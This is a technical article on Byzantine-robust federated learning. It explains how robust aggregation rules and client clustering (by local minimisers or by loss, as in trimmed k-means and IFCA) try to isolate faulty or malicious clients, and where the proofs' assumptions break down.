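# Clustering federated learning clients by loss or model weights to isolate Byzantine nodes, and how weight-based clustering fails

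## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and the reason for grouping clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions who hold them. A server coordinates the clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own data and sends back only the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and gave photo ranking and next-word prediction on phones as the motivating uses.

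Since the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot directly check that a client did the training. One family of defences first groups clients by their losses or model parameters, then looks for corrupted contributions. The groups serve as a proxy for the data the server cannot see, so the defence depends on how well they reflect that data.

### A training round

A model here is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which one can treat as a vector $w$. At the start of a round the server picks some clients at random and sends each of them the current global model $\Theta$. Client $i$ starts from $\Theta$ and runs gradient descent on its own data, repeatedly shifting the parameters in the direction that lowers its error, until it arrives at a parameter vector $\theta_i$. The difference $\delta_i = \theta_i - \Theta$ is its update. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight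 to clients with more examples, and the average becomes the next global model. It makes no difference to the average whether clients send $\theta_i$ or $\delta_i$, because averaging the parameter vectors gives $\Theta$ plus the average update. (In some versions each client sends a single gradient, the direction of steepest increase in its error, and the server takes the step. The defences below apply to gradients and updates alike.)

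The error that client $i$ tries to lower is its empirical risk, or loss:

$$F_i(w)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell(w;x_{ij})$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of examples the client holds and $\ell(w;x_{ij})$ is the error of model $w$ on one of them. For a given model, the loss is a single number. The local minimiser, $\hat w_i=\arg\min_w F_i(w)$, is the parameter vector at which the loss is lowest. A client that stops after a few passes over its data usually has not reached this minimiser.

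If every client's examples were a random sample from one common pool, the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID), and all the functions $F_i$ would approximate the same function. Real clients mostly hold non-IID data, whose distribution differs from client to client. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists several ways this happens. Labels differ by region, as with kangaroos, which are found in Australia and in zoos. People write the same words with different strokes, parked cars are covered in snow only in some places, two users may attach different sentiments to the same sentence, and some clients have far more data than others. Most experiments simulate only the skew in labels and quantity because, as *FL-CLEANER* (2025) points out, differences in features and data quality are hard to simulate.

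### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all, through fault or malice; every other client is honest. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which participants must reach agreement even though some of them lie. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that Byzantine machines may also know the whole system and collude.

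Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client can control a plain average. To make the average of $n$ clients' vectors equal any vector $U$, the attacker sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other clients' vectors.

An untargeted attack degrades the whole model, while a backdoor leaves it accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. In the survey's example, a small visual mark makes the model label a "green car" as a "bird". Backdoors are harder to detect because overall accuracy barely changes and the attacker can train the malicious update to avoid detection. *BoBa* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks whose training objective penalizes the distance between the malicious update and the average honest one.

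### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. Yin and colleagues analysed two such rules, both of which treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean drops the largest fraction $\beta$ and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, works on whole vectors. It assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine. For each vector, Krum adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then outputs the vector with the lowest total. The proof of its robustness requires $2f+2<n$.

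Suppose a model has a single parameter and five clients, at most one of them Byzantine. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, which average 1.15. The fifth is Byzantine and sends 50, which raises the plain average to 10.92. The median is 1.2. The trimmed mean with $\beta=1/5$ drops 0.9 and 50 and comes to 1.23. Krum totals the squared distances from each value to its two nearest neighbours and outputs 1.0, which has the lowest total ($0.01+0.04=0.05$). All three results are close to the honest average.

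If the fifth client is instead honest, and is the only one whose data contain some rare label, it sends 6. The server should then compute 2.12, the average of all five values.

| | Fifth client Byzantine, sends 50 | Fifth client honest, sends 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest clients | 1.15 | 2.12 |
| Plain average | 10.92 | 2.12 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

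The three robust outputs have not moved. Any fifth value above 1.5 produces them, whoever sent it and why.

This does not contradict the original theorems, because their assumptions exclude the problem. Blanchard and colleagues assume the honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, and Yin and colleagues assume all the data come from one distribution. Under those assumptions, a vector's distance from the others is evidence of a fault.

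### What non-IID data do to these rules

Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA* (a different method from BoBa, despite the name), call the effect selection bias. When honest gradients form two clusters, the standard rules they examine settle on the larger one even if nobody is attacking. If each cluster holds one class of data, the trained model predicts that class for everything. An example from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, is starker still. An odd number of clients send +1 or −1 in almost equal numbers, so the true mean is close to zero, yet Krum and the median return +1 or −1. (A trimmed mean would do well here, since it cuts equally from both ends. It fails when the unusual clients are few, as in the table.)

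Krum and the median can reduce accuracy on non-IID data even when there are no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 20 clients, no attackers and each digit rarer than the last. On non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%; on IID data, both robust rules stayed above 97%. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and skewed the labels so strongly that some clients lacked whole classes. With clients sending single gradients and no attackers present, Krum and the median finished at 10%, which is chance, against 81.15% for the plain mean. When clients took 50 local steps per round, the gap was smaller, with 63.35% for the mean, 57.62% for the median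 and 27.09% for Krum. The trimmed mean showed no such loss in the attack-free runs, but on MNIST its accuracy matched the plain mean's to the second decimal, which suggests that it was trimming little or nothing.

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, put the difficulty in one inequality. For a broad class of robust rules $A$, the output differs from the honest average $\bar u_H$ by at most

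$$\|A(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_H\|^2\le \frac{\kappa}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|u_i-\bar u_H\|^2$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients, $u_i$ is what client $i$ sends, and $\kappa$ typically grows in proportion to $f/n$. The sum measures how far honest clients spread around their own average. Part of that spread is sampling noise, which shrinks as clients collect more data. The rest comes from real differences between their distributions, and no amount of data removes it.

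Newer rules have the same problem. Centred clipping, which shortens any vector that lies too far from a running centre, lost no accuracy in the attack-free MNIST test. But *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that it gives biased results when outliers are present and fails when they are numerous and the data differ strongly. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), by Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, gives the first proof that MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that practitioners often prefer, is robust. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that on non-IID data Krum itself may swing between honest subgroups or treat an attack placed in the middle as the honest consensus.

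### Grouping first, filtering second

The inequality also suggests reducing the spread among honest clients before applying the rule. Karimireddy and colleagues average clients in random buckets of $s$, which divides the variance by $s$ but can multiply the Byzantine share by $s$, since one bad client corrupts its bucket's average. Toso and colleagues have clients share only part of the model and keep a personal final layer. Clustering aims to group clients with similar data. If it succeeds, the spread within each group is small, and a rule designed for IID data has a reasonable chance of working there.

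One of the two ways researchers use clustering against Byzantine clients is to isolate the attackers in their own group. A scheme that Li and colleagues tested splits the clients into two groups by the angles between their updates and averages only the larger group. It relies on honest clients being the majority and sending similar updates, so it can exclude an honest client with unusual data, much as Krum does.

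The other use of grouping is to filter inside every group. Ghosh, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment*, form groups meant to match the clients' data distributions, assume that any group may contain Byzantine clients, and apply a robust rule such as the trimmed mean in each. Wang and colleagues likewise look for backdoors within groups. An unusual honest client keeps its influence if its group contains enough similar clients. The drawback is that Byzantine clients can be a majority in a small group even when they are a minority overall.

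The clustering algorithm is usually a standard one. K-means starts from $K$ provisional centres, assigns each client to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its clients, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Hierarchical clustering starts with each client in its own group and merges the two closest groups until it reaches a chosen number of groups or a distance limit. Density-based methods such as DBSCAN group points that lie close together and label isolated points as noise. They don't need a preset number of groups, and a defender can treat the noise points as suspects, but they also label an isolated honest client as noise.

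### The assumption in symbols

Let $P_i$ be the data distribution of client $i$, let $m_i$ be the metric used for clustering (a loss value, a parameter vector or an update), and let $d$ be a distance. Filtering inside groups assumes that for honest clients $i$ and $j$

$$P_i=P_j\;\Rightarrow\; d(m_i,m_j)\le\varepsilon, \qquad P_i\ne P_j\;\Rightarrow\; d(m_i,m_j)\ge\gamma, \qquad \gamma>\varepsilon$$

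and that for every Byzantine client $b$ in a group $G$

$$s_G(b)>\max_{i\in G,\ i\ \text{honest}} s_G(i)$$

where $s_G$ is some score of how odd a client looks within its group, such as the distance of its update from the group's median. If honest clients lie within a radius $r$ of their cluster's true centre, and the closest two centres are a separation $\Delta$ apart, then $\varepsilon=2r$ and $\gamma=\Delta-2r$, so the condition on honest clients holds whenever $\Delta>4r$.

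Ghosh and colleagues assume that clients are close together within a cluster and that clusters are far apart. Wang and colleagues think existing methods generally make the same assumption, and doubt that it holds well enough. Even where it holds, it does not imply that Byzantine clients stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues built an attack in which every Byzantine client copies one honest client and so gets the same score. With 5 copiers among 25 clients on non-IID MNIST, accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the median, while plain averaging still reached 92.73%.

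Isolating the attackers requires the stronger assumption that, roughly, they lie further from the honest clients than the honest groups lie from one another. Otherwise, splitting the clients into two clusters will separate one honest group from another.

### Loss values, minimisers and updates

In the 2019 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, each client sends its local minimiser $\hat w_i$ to the server, which clusters these vectors of model weights. Wang and colleagues incorrectly say that the algorithm clusters clients by their "empirical risk value", which is a loss.

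Clients with different minimisers can have the same lowest loss. Suppose one client holds the numbers 1 and 3, another holds 11 and 13, and the model is a single number $w$ trained with mean squared error. The minimisers are 2 and 12, but the lowest loss each client can reach is 1. Clustering by minimiser separates these clients while clustering by lowest loss groups them together, so a proof about minimisers does not support a method that clusters losses.

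Clustering clients by their parameter vectors often gives the same result as clustering them by their updates. In a standard training round, all clients start from the same $\Theta$, so $\theta_i-\theta_j=\delta_i-\delta_j$. The Euclidean distance between any two clients is therefore the same whether it is computed from parameters or updates, and so is any clustering based only on those distances. If clients start from different models, the distance between their parameter vectors also depends on the difference between their starting points.

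The equivalence fails for cosine similarity even when clients share a starting point, because cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, and those depend on the choice of origin. Let the starting point be $\Theta=(10,0)$, and let two clients finish at $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. Their updates, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, point in opposite directions and have cosine similarity −1, while their parameter vectors have cosine similarity 0.98. A method that clusters by angle would therefore separate these clients if it used their updates but probably group them together if it used their parameters. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so, as Li and colleagues note, an attacker can amplify an update enormously without changing how it is clustered.

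## Proofs for clustering clients by their locally trained parameters

Ghosh and colleagues proved that a server can group clients by their local minimisers and learn nearly the right model for each group without identifying the Byzantine clients. The proof requires a convex loss and well-separated clusters, and the share of attackers it tolerates falls quickly as the model grows.

In their setting there are $m$ clients, a fraction $\alpha$ of which are Byzantine, and each client holds $n$ examples. (In the condition for Krum, $n$ was the number of clients.) The honest clients belong to $K$ clusters, and all clients in a cluster draw their examples from the same distribution. The server wants one model per cluster, ideally $w_k^*$ for cluster $k$, the parameter vector with the lowest average error over the cluster's whole distribution rather than over one client's sample.

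### The three stages

Each client first trains to completion on its own data and sends its local minimiser to the server. A client that cannot store its data can instead process examples as they arrive and send the average of its parameter vectors over the run, which gives a guarantee of the same order. The server clusters these vectors once, and each cluster then trains its own model. In each round, the server sends out the cluster's current model, the clients return gradients, and the server takes a step using their trimmed mean. The local minimisers are used only to form the clusters.

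An attacker can therefore send an ordinary minimiser, join the cluster of its choice and misbehave once joint training begins. The proofs allow for this by assuming the worst case, in which all $\alpha m$ Byzantine clients join the same cluster. A trimmed mean requires an honest majority, so even if the clustering makes no mistakes, the attackers must be fewer than the honest clients in the smallest cluster. With $K$ equal clusters, this means $\alpha<1/(K+1)$. For five clusters, fewer than one client in six can be Byzantine, although the problem statement allows any fraction up to a half.

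Because clustering happens only once, an honest client that is put in the wrong group stays there, whereas methods that cluster by loss can regroup clients every round.

### Joining clients that lie close together

*Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) illustrates the same problem with the simplest case, estimating a mean. If the loss is the squared distance between $w$ and each data point, a client's local minimiser is the average of its data. Suppose two clusters have true means 0 and 10, and every honest client's average lies within 2 of its cluster's mean. The averages of two honest clients are then at most 4 apart if the clients share a cluster and at least 6 apart otherwise, so a threshold of 5 sorts every honest pair correctly.

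The "edge cutting" rule of Ghosh and colleagues does this for vectors. The server links every pair of clients, cuts the links longer than about half the separation $\Delta$, and takes the $K$ largest cliques, a clique being a set of clients that all have links to one another. (The published pseudocode has the comparison backwards and cuts the short links, but the proof makes the intention clear.)

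The proof has to show that local minimisers really do lie close to $w_k^*$. It starts from a standard result in convex learning: a client with enough examples learns a model whose error on the cluster's distribution is close to the lowest possible. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so a model with nearly the lowest error must also lie near the minimiser. With high probability, every honest client in cluster $k$ then satisfies

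$$\|\hat w_i-w_k^*\|\le r,\qquad r^2=O\!\left(\frac{G^2L\log m}{\lambda^3 n}\right)$$

where $G$ is an upper limit on the slope of the loss and $L$ on its curvature. As in the example, the rule then makes no mistakes on honest clients if $\Delta>4r$.

The proofs require each client to have a lot of data. Since $r$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, clusters half as far apart need four times as many examples per client. $G^2$ can also grow in proportion to the number of parameters $d$, in which case $n$ has to be of order $d\log m$. For 100 clients and a model with 10,000 parameters, that is about 46,000 examples per client, ignoring constant factors. A client with that much data could train a decent model by itself, so it would have much less reason to join. Ghosh and colleagues call the requirement strict and expect real clients to fall short of it.

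*An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022), which also begins by grouping local models by distance in one shot, proves that once the condition holds, the probability of a wrong grouping falls exponentially with the amount of data $n$.

### Trimmed k-means

For clients with little data, Ghosh and colleagues use trimmed k-means, a modification of k-means. Ordinary k-means moves each centre to the mean of its group. Jana, Yang and Kulkarni (2023) point out in *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* that a single adversarial point, placed far enough away, can ruin the centre of whichever group it joins. In trimmed k-means, the server instead finds the group's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the group's vectors. The new centre is the average of the vectors within a distance $C\sigma\sqrt d$ of that median, where $C$ is a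 constant. The server then reassigns every client to the nearest centre and repeats the process.

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in each coordinate of an honest client's minimiser. Noise of size $\sigma$ in $d$ coordinates adds up to a vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so a much smaller ball would leave out honest clients. (The server must also have some idea of $\sigma$, or it can't draw the ball.)

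In the earlier example with clusters at 0 and 10, the first group might contain honest clients at −1, 0, 0.5 and 1 and an attacker at 40. The plain mean is then 8.1. An honest client of the other cluster at 9 is closer to 8.1 than to 10, so it moves to the wrong group. The geometric median, which in one dimension is the ordinary median, is 0.5. A ball of radius 3 around it excludes the attacker, and the new centre is the mean of the remaining four clients, 0.125.

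How fast this converges is clearest for two clusters centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with Gaussian noise. Let $\rho_s$ be the fraction of honest clients in the wrong group after $s$ rounds, $h$ the number of honest clients, and $q$ the ratio of $\|\theta\|$ to the noise, which the proof adjusts downwards when $d$ is large compared with $h$. Then

$$\rho_{s+1}\le \rho_s\left(\rho_s+\frac{8}{q^2}\right)+\frac{2}{q^2}+\sqrt{\frac{4\log h}{h}}$$

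When $q$ and $h$ are both very large, the misclustering rate is roughly squared each round, from 0.4 to 0.16 to 0.026. But the last term is not always negligible. It is 0.06 for 10,000 honest clients and 0.43 for 100, and with 100 the inequality barely constrains the misclustering rate.

After about $3\log m$ rounds, the sharper bound $\rho_s\le\exp(-\|\theta\|^2/16\sigma^2)$ holds. If this bound is below $1/h$, the clustering must be perfect, because even one misplaced client would make $\rho_s$ at least $1/h$. For 100 honest clients, this happens when $\|\theta\|$ exceeds about $8.6\sigma$, provided $h$ is large enough for the theorem to apply.

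### What the assumptions rule out

The convexity assumption excludes neural networks, whose loss has many minima, so a client has no single local minimiser to send. The theorems also require strong convexity on each individual example. The squared error of a linear model on one example is flat in every direction except one, so linear regression meets this requirement only with an added penalty on large parameters. Ghosh and colleagues give a version without strong convexity, which bounds a model's excess error instead of its distance from $w_k^*$, but the argument for the threshold rule still relies on strong convexity.

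For trimmed k-means they assume without proof that the honest local minimisers are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations from the cluster's centre are at least as rare as under a bell curve. This excludes populations in which a few honest clients, perhaps those with very little data, produce wildly different parameters. They support the assumption with the example of linear regression with Gaussian noise, where the local minimiser is itself Gaussian. But the formula for that minimiser inverts a matrix that has no inverse when a client has fewer examples than parameters, so the example does not justify the assumption for such clients, even though small $n$ was the reason for introducing trimmed k-means.

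The clusters must also be at least a constant times $\sigma\sqrt K$ apart. According to *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019), existing guarantees for ordinary k-means require the same order of separation, so this requirement is not due to the attackers. It excludes clients whose data vary gradually, with no gaps between groups. Yi, You and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, object to a more basic assumption, that clients in the same cluster have the same data distribution. Their own analysis assumes only that the spread of honest clients' gradients around the average is limited.

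Good initialisation is probably the most awkward condition, since the server has to start near an answer it does not have. In the two-cluster case the starting labels need only be somewhat better than random guesses. In the general case each starting centre must lie within a distance

$$\Delta\left(\frac12-\frac{4}{\sqrt{q_K}}-\text{a small constant}\right),\qquad q_K=\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{1+Kd/h}}$$

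of the true one, where $\gamma$ is the smallest cluster's share of the honest clients. A distance cannot be negative, so $q_K$ must exceed 64. With 100 honest clients, five equal clusters and 100 parameters, that means $\Delta>350\sigma$, far more than $\sigma\sqrt5$. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually loose, and the algorithm may work well below them. Still, the dimension enters the separation here even though the headline condition does not mention it.

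The number of honest clients, $h$, must also be large enough that $h\gamma^2$ is at least a constant times $K\log h$. For equal clusters, $\gamma=1/K$, so $h$ must be at least a constant times $K^3\log h$. Even if the constant were 1, which is smaller than the one in the proof, five clusters would need about 850 honest clients.

### The error bound and the oracle

Let $\tilde w_k$ be the model that cluster $k$ ends up with and $M_k$ the number of honest clients that truly belong to it. Under either clustering rule the result has the form

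$$\|\tilde w_k-w_k^*\|\le\tilde O\left(\frac{\tilde\alpha_k d}{\sqrt n}+\frac{d}{\sqrt{nM_k}}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, and $\tilde\alpha_k$ is the effective Byzantine fraction, which counts misplaced honest clients together with real attackers. The second term is the ordinary sampling error from pooling the examples of $M_k$ clients, and it shrinks as more clients join. The first does not. If $\tilde\alpha_k$ is 10%, the two terms are equal at $M_k=100$, and beyond that point extra clients bring little benefit unless each of them also has more data.

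Ghosh and colleagues compare this with an oracle that knows which cluster each honest client belongs to, but not which clients are Byzantine. The threshold rule matches the oracle's bound because, with high probability, it places every honest client correctly. Trimmed k-means also matches it for two symmetric clusters if $\|\theta\|/\sigma$ is at least of order $\sqrt{\log m}$. With more clusters, trimmed k-means has an additional error proportional to the misclustering rate. The proven upper bound on that rate does not go to zero even for clusters that are infinitely far apart, because it includes the fraction of clients that fall outside the balls.

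For a fixed number of parameters, no algorithm can improve on the way the oracle's bound depends on $n$ and $M_k$. The factor $d$ is worse than necessary. Replacing the trimmed mean in joint training with iterative filtering, a robust average designed for high dimensions, changes the bound to

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde\alpha_k}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{nM_k}}\right)$$

which has the best possible dependence on $d$ but a worse one on attackers. An effective Byzantine fraction of 1% now enters as 10%.

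### Why large models tolerate fewer attackers

A careful attacker sends a point just inside the ball instead of 40, so the server includes it in the average. The ball has radius $C\sigma\sqrt d$, so a fraction $\alpha'$ of such attackers can shift a cluster's centre by up to $2\alpha'C\sigma\sqrt d$. The clusters may be only about $\sigma\sqrt K$ apart, so for a fixed number of clusters the shift stays small by comparison only if $\alpha'$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. This is the condition in the general theorem, where $\alpha'$ counts only the attackers that survive trimming.

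The theorem for two symmetric clusters has a stricter condition, requiring $\alpha$ to be below a constant times $1/d$. Its proof multiplies the length of a client's vector by the length of the shift, and since each can be of order $\sigma\sqrt d$, the product contributes a factor of $d$. The easier problem has the stricter limit, which suggests that the $1/d$ comes from the proof and not from the algorithm.

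Iterative filtering can also replace the trimming step inside the clustering. Attackers cannot move an average far without inflating the variance in the direction they are pushing, so the algorithm looks for directions with suspiciously high variance, removes the points responsible and repeats. For two symmetric clusters, Ghosh and colleagues prove that this version tolerates $\alpha$ up to 1/16 in any dimension, if the starting centre is within $\|\theta\|/2$ of the true one. They say the analysis extends to more clusters but do not carry out the extension.

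The theorem still requires a number of clients that grows with the dimension, at least on the order of $d/\alpha$, because the algorithm must estimate variances in $d$ dimensions from one vector per client. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Parameters $d$ | Tolerated share, order $1/d$ | Tolerated share, order $1/\sqrt d$ | Clients that filtering needs at $\alpha=1/16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
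| 100 | 1% | 10% | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 160,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 16 million |

A neural network with a million parameters is small. The filtering theorem also assumes a weaker attacker, whose vectors are drawn independently from some fixed distribution. Real attackers could coordinate, or look at the honest vectors before choosing their own.

### Later proofs

Requiring clusters to be further apart can also make the shift harmless. Jana, Yang and Kulkarni use the coordinate-wise median for the centres and Euclidean distance for assigning points. Their method tolerates almost as many outliers as there are points in the smallest cluster, even if an adversary sees all the data before adding them. For a fixed number of similar-sized clusters, the method needs $\Delta$ to be of order $\sigma\sqrt d$. They expect that projecting the data to $K$ dimensions first would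 reduce this to $\sigma\sqrt K$, but don't work out the details. The method must also start with slightly more than half of each cluster labelled correctly.

Ghosh and colleagues left two problems for future work, weakening the sub-Gaussian assumption and finding a better initialisation. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni (2024), in *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models*, solve both in a restricted setting. Their initialisation searches for tight groups of points and leaves out the most distant points when it scores a candidate set of centres. It tolerates a constant fraction of adversarial points and does not require thin tails. But the theorems hold only when the number of clusters and the dimension stay below a fixed constant, so they do not cover models with thousands of parameters or more. The running time also grows very fast with the number of clusters.

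Most later work on federated learning has moved away from clustering finished local models. Werner, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, group clients by their gradients during training. They prove that, even when some clients are malicious, convergence eventually matches that of a server that knows the true clusters. *EBS-CFL* (2025) still needs a good starting point, because its guarantee applies only once each cluster's model is closer to its optimum than half the separation between clusters, and closer still if the loss curves unevenly.

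Statisticians study a closely related problem called multi-task learning, where each client is a task and Byzantine clients are outlier tasks. The estimators in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) use whatever similarity the tasks have but stay close to a task's own data when the assumed structure does not fit, which avoids some of the damage from forcing an unusual client into a cluster. The theory is still some way from covering deep learning. For example, *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) is limited to linear regression, where it aims to remove the requirement in earlier robust analyses that every task's data be well-conditioned, meaning roughly that the inputs vary enough in all directions.

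### Simulations and the Yahoo data

Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic linear regressions with 100 clients and five clusters. Each cluster's true coefficients were a random string of zeros and ones, and the attackers' coefficients were random strings of zeros and threes. The clustering started with 60% of the honest clients in the right group. Ordinary k-means settled at a misclustering rate of 0.4, the same as at the start, while the rate for trimmed k-means fell within a few rounds.

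Robust clustering also improved the final models. Ordinary k-means gave an estimation error at least 53% higher than trimmed k-means or a version that uses the geometric median without trimming. Replacing the plain mean with the trimmed mean in joint training reduced the error by at least a further 29%. But the error was orders of magnitude larger when clients took five gradient steps between rounds, as they would in ordinary federated learning, and the server took a trimmed mean of their models. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to poor updates from individual clients.

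These runs lie outside the theorem, which requires at least several hundred clients for five clusters. The algorithm still worked, which is mild evidence that the conditions are stricter than necessary. But the attack was easy to defend against, because with 100 coefficients, two honest clusters are typically about 7 apart, while an attacker is about 19 from any honest cluster. Nobody tested attackers that stay just inside the ball, which is the case that limits the proof.

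Jana, Yang and Kulkarni varied the position of the outliers in simulations with four clusters of 100 points and 40 outliers. As the outliers moved away together, ordinary k-means eventually put them in a cluster of their own. Because k-means was limited to four clusters, the four honest groups then had to share the other three, and the error settled at a high level.

For real data, Ghosh and colleagues used a Yahoo dataset of 103,174 search queries with 595 features each. They linked queries that lay within a chosen distance of each other, took the four large connected groups as the true clusters, and discarded the small groups. They made each honest client from a random batch of 50 queries in one cluster. To make 80 Byzantine clients, 30% of the total, they drew batches from the unused queries and added 0.5 or −0.5 at random to every coordinate of each batch's average. The task was to recover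 the average features of each cluster. Starting from random centres, trimmed k-means followed by a trimmed mean had an error of 0.125, compared with 0.256 for ordinary k-means followed by a plain mean. The geometric median without trimming did about as well as trimmed k-means, so the trimming may be unnecessary.

The random start counts in the algorithm's favour, since the theorem requires a good one. The share of attackers also exceeded what the theorem permits. If 80 clients are 30% of the total, there are about 187 honest ones, and the smallest of four clusters has at most 46. The attackers could have outnumbered that cluster if they had all moved into it, but their perturbations were random, not coordinated. The clusters had gaps between them because the experimenters defined them by a distance threshold. The synthetic clients fitted linear regressions and the Yahoo clients computed averages,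 so neither experiment involved a neural network.

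## Proofs for clustering clients by their loss

A server can also group clients by loss, without comparing their parameters. It maintains several models, and each client joins the one with the lowest loss on its data. Tao, Yang and Kulkarni proved in *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* that this method can work when some clients are Byzantine. The proof requires good starting models, and with ten equal clusters it tolerates only about 1.2% Byzantine clients.

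### IFCA and HypCluster

*An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA). The server starts with $K$ models $w_1,\dots,w_K$, one for each expected cluster, and sends all $K$ to the participating clients in each round. Client $i$ computes the loss $F_i(w_j)$ of every model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest loss. It then computes a gradient for that model, or trains it for a few steps, and returns the result with the model's index. The server averages the results for each model separately and uses the averages to update the models for the next round.

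IFCA compares the losses of several models on one client, so it can separate clients that have the same lowest loss, such as the two in the earlier example, which held the numbers 1 and 3 and the numbers 11 and 13. Suppose the server's two models are 4 and 9. The first client's losses are 5 and 50, so it picks 4. The second client's are 65 and 10, so it picks 9. Further training moves the models to 2 and 12. With this squared-error loss, the best model for a client is the one closest to the average of its data, so the choice is the same as the assignment step of k-means.

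Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020) independently proposed a very similar algorithm, HypCluster, in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*. They prefer using loss to comparing data directly because loss ties the groups to the task. In face recognition, for example, comparing the images might separate indoor photographs from outdoor ones. Their theorem shows that, with enough data, the average loss clients measure on their own examples is close to the average loss on new data, whichever models the server has. Both losses could still be high, and HypCluster, like k-means, may miss the best solution. The IFCA theorem goes further and shows that each model approaches its cluster's best parameters $w_j^*$.

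IFCA also worked in experiments with neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. Ghosh and colleagues rotated the MNIST digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to create four clusters, with 1,200 clients holding 200 images each. IFCA reached 95.25% accuracy, compared with 89.73% for one global model and 80.05% for clients training alone. The experiment had no attackers, and its clusters were distinct by design. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, HypCluster beat a single global model but lost to several methods that do not use clusters. The IFCA paper suggests that FEMNIST may have no clear clusters.

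### How often an honest client picks the wrong model

The proof assumes that the average loss over a cluster's whole distribution curves upwards at a rate between $\lambda$ and $L$ in every direction. The loss on an individual example need not be convex, so linear regression qualifies without the added penalty that the three-stage algorithm's proof requires. The loss on a single example must have a variance of at most $\eta^2$. Each of the server's models must lie within $\frac14\sqrt{\lambda/L}\,\Delta$ of its cluster's optimum, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two closest optima.

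Take an honest client from cluster 1 and let $F$ be the true average loss for that cluster. The limits on curvature give

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_1^*\|^2\;\le\;F(w)-F(w_1^*)\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\|w-w_1^*\|^2$$

The right model, $w_1$, is close to $w_1^*$, so its loss exceeds the minimum by at most

$$\frac L2\cdot\frac{\lambda}{16L}\Delta^2=\frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{32}$$

Any other model is at least $\Delta-\frac14\Delta=\frac34\Delta$ from $w_1^*$, so its loss exceeds the minimum by at least

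$$\frac\lambda2\cdot\frac{9}{16}\Delta^2=\frac{9\lambda\Delta^2}{32}$$

The true losses of the two models therefore differ by at least $\lambda\Delta^2/4$.

The client sees only averages over its $n$ examples. To prefer a given wrong model, it must misjudge at least one of the two losses by half the gap, $\lambda\Delta^2/8$. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity with variance $v$ lands at least $t$ from its mean with probability at most $v/t^2$. Here $v$ is at most $\eta^2/n$, and there are two losses to misjudge, so the chance $q$ of picking that wrong model satisfies

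$$q\;\le\;2\cdot\frac{\eta^2/n}{(\lambda\Delta^2/8)^2}=\frac{128\,\eta^2}{\lambda^2\Delta^4 n}$$

With $K$ clusters, the chance of picking any wrong model is at most $K-1$ times this.

For two clusters with $\eta=\lambda=\Delta=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the bound is 1.3%. Halving the data doubles it to 2.6%. Halving the separation $\Delta$ instead multiplies it by 16, to 20%, and halving the separation again pushes it above 100%. The full convergence theorem is stricter and, when there are many clients, requires $\Delta$ to be at least of order $n^{-1/5}$, so clusters half as far apart need 32 times as much data per client.

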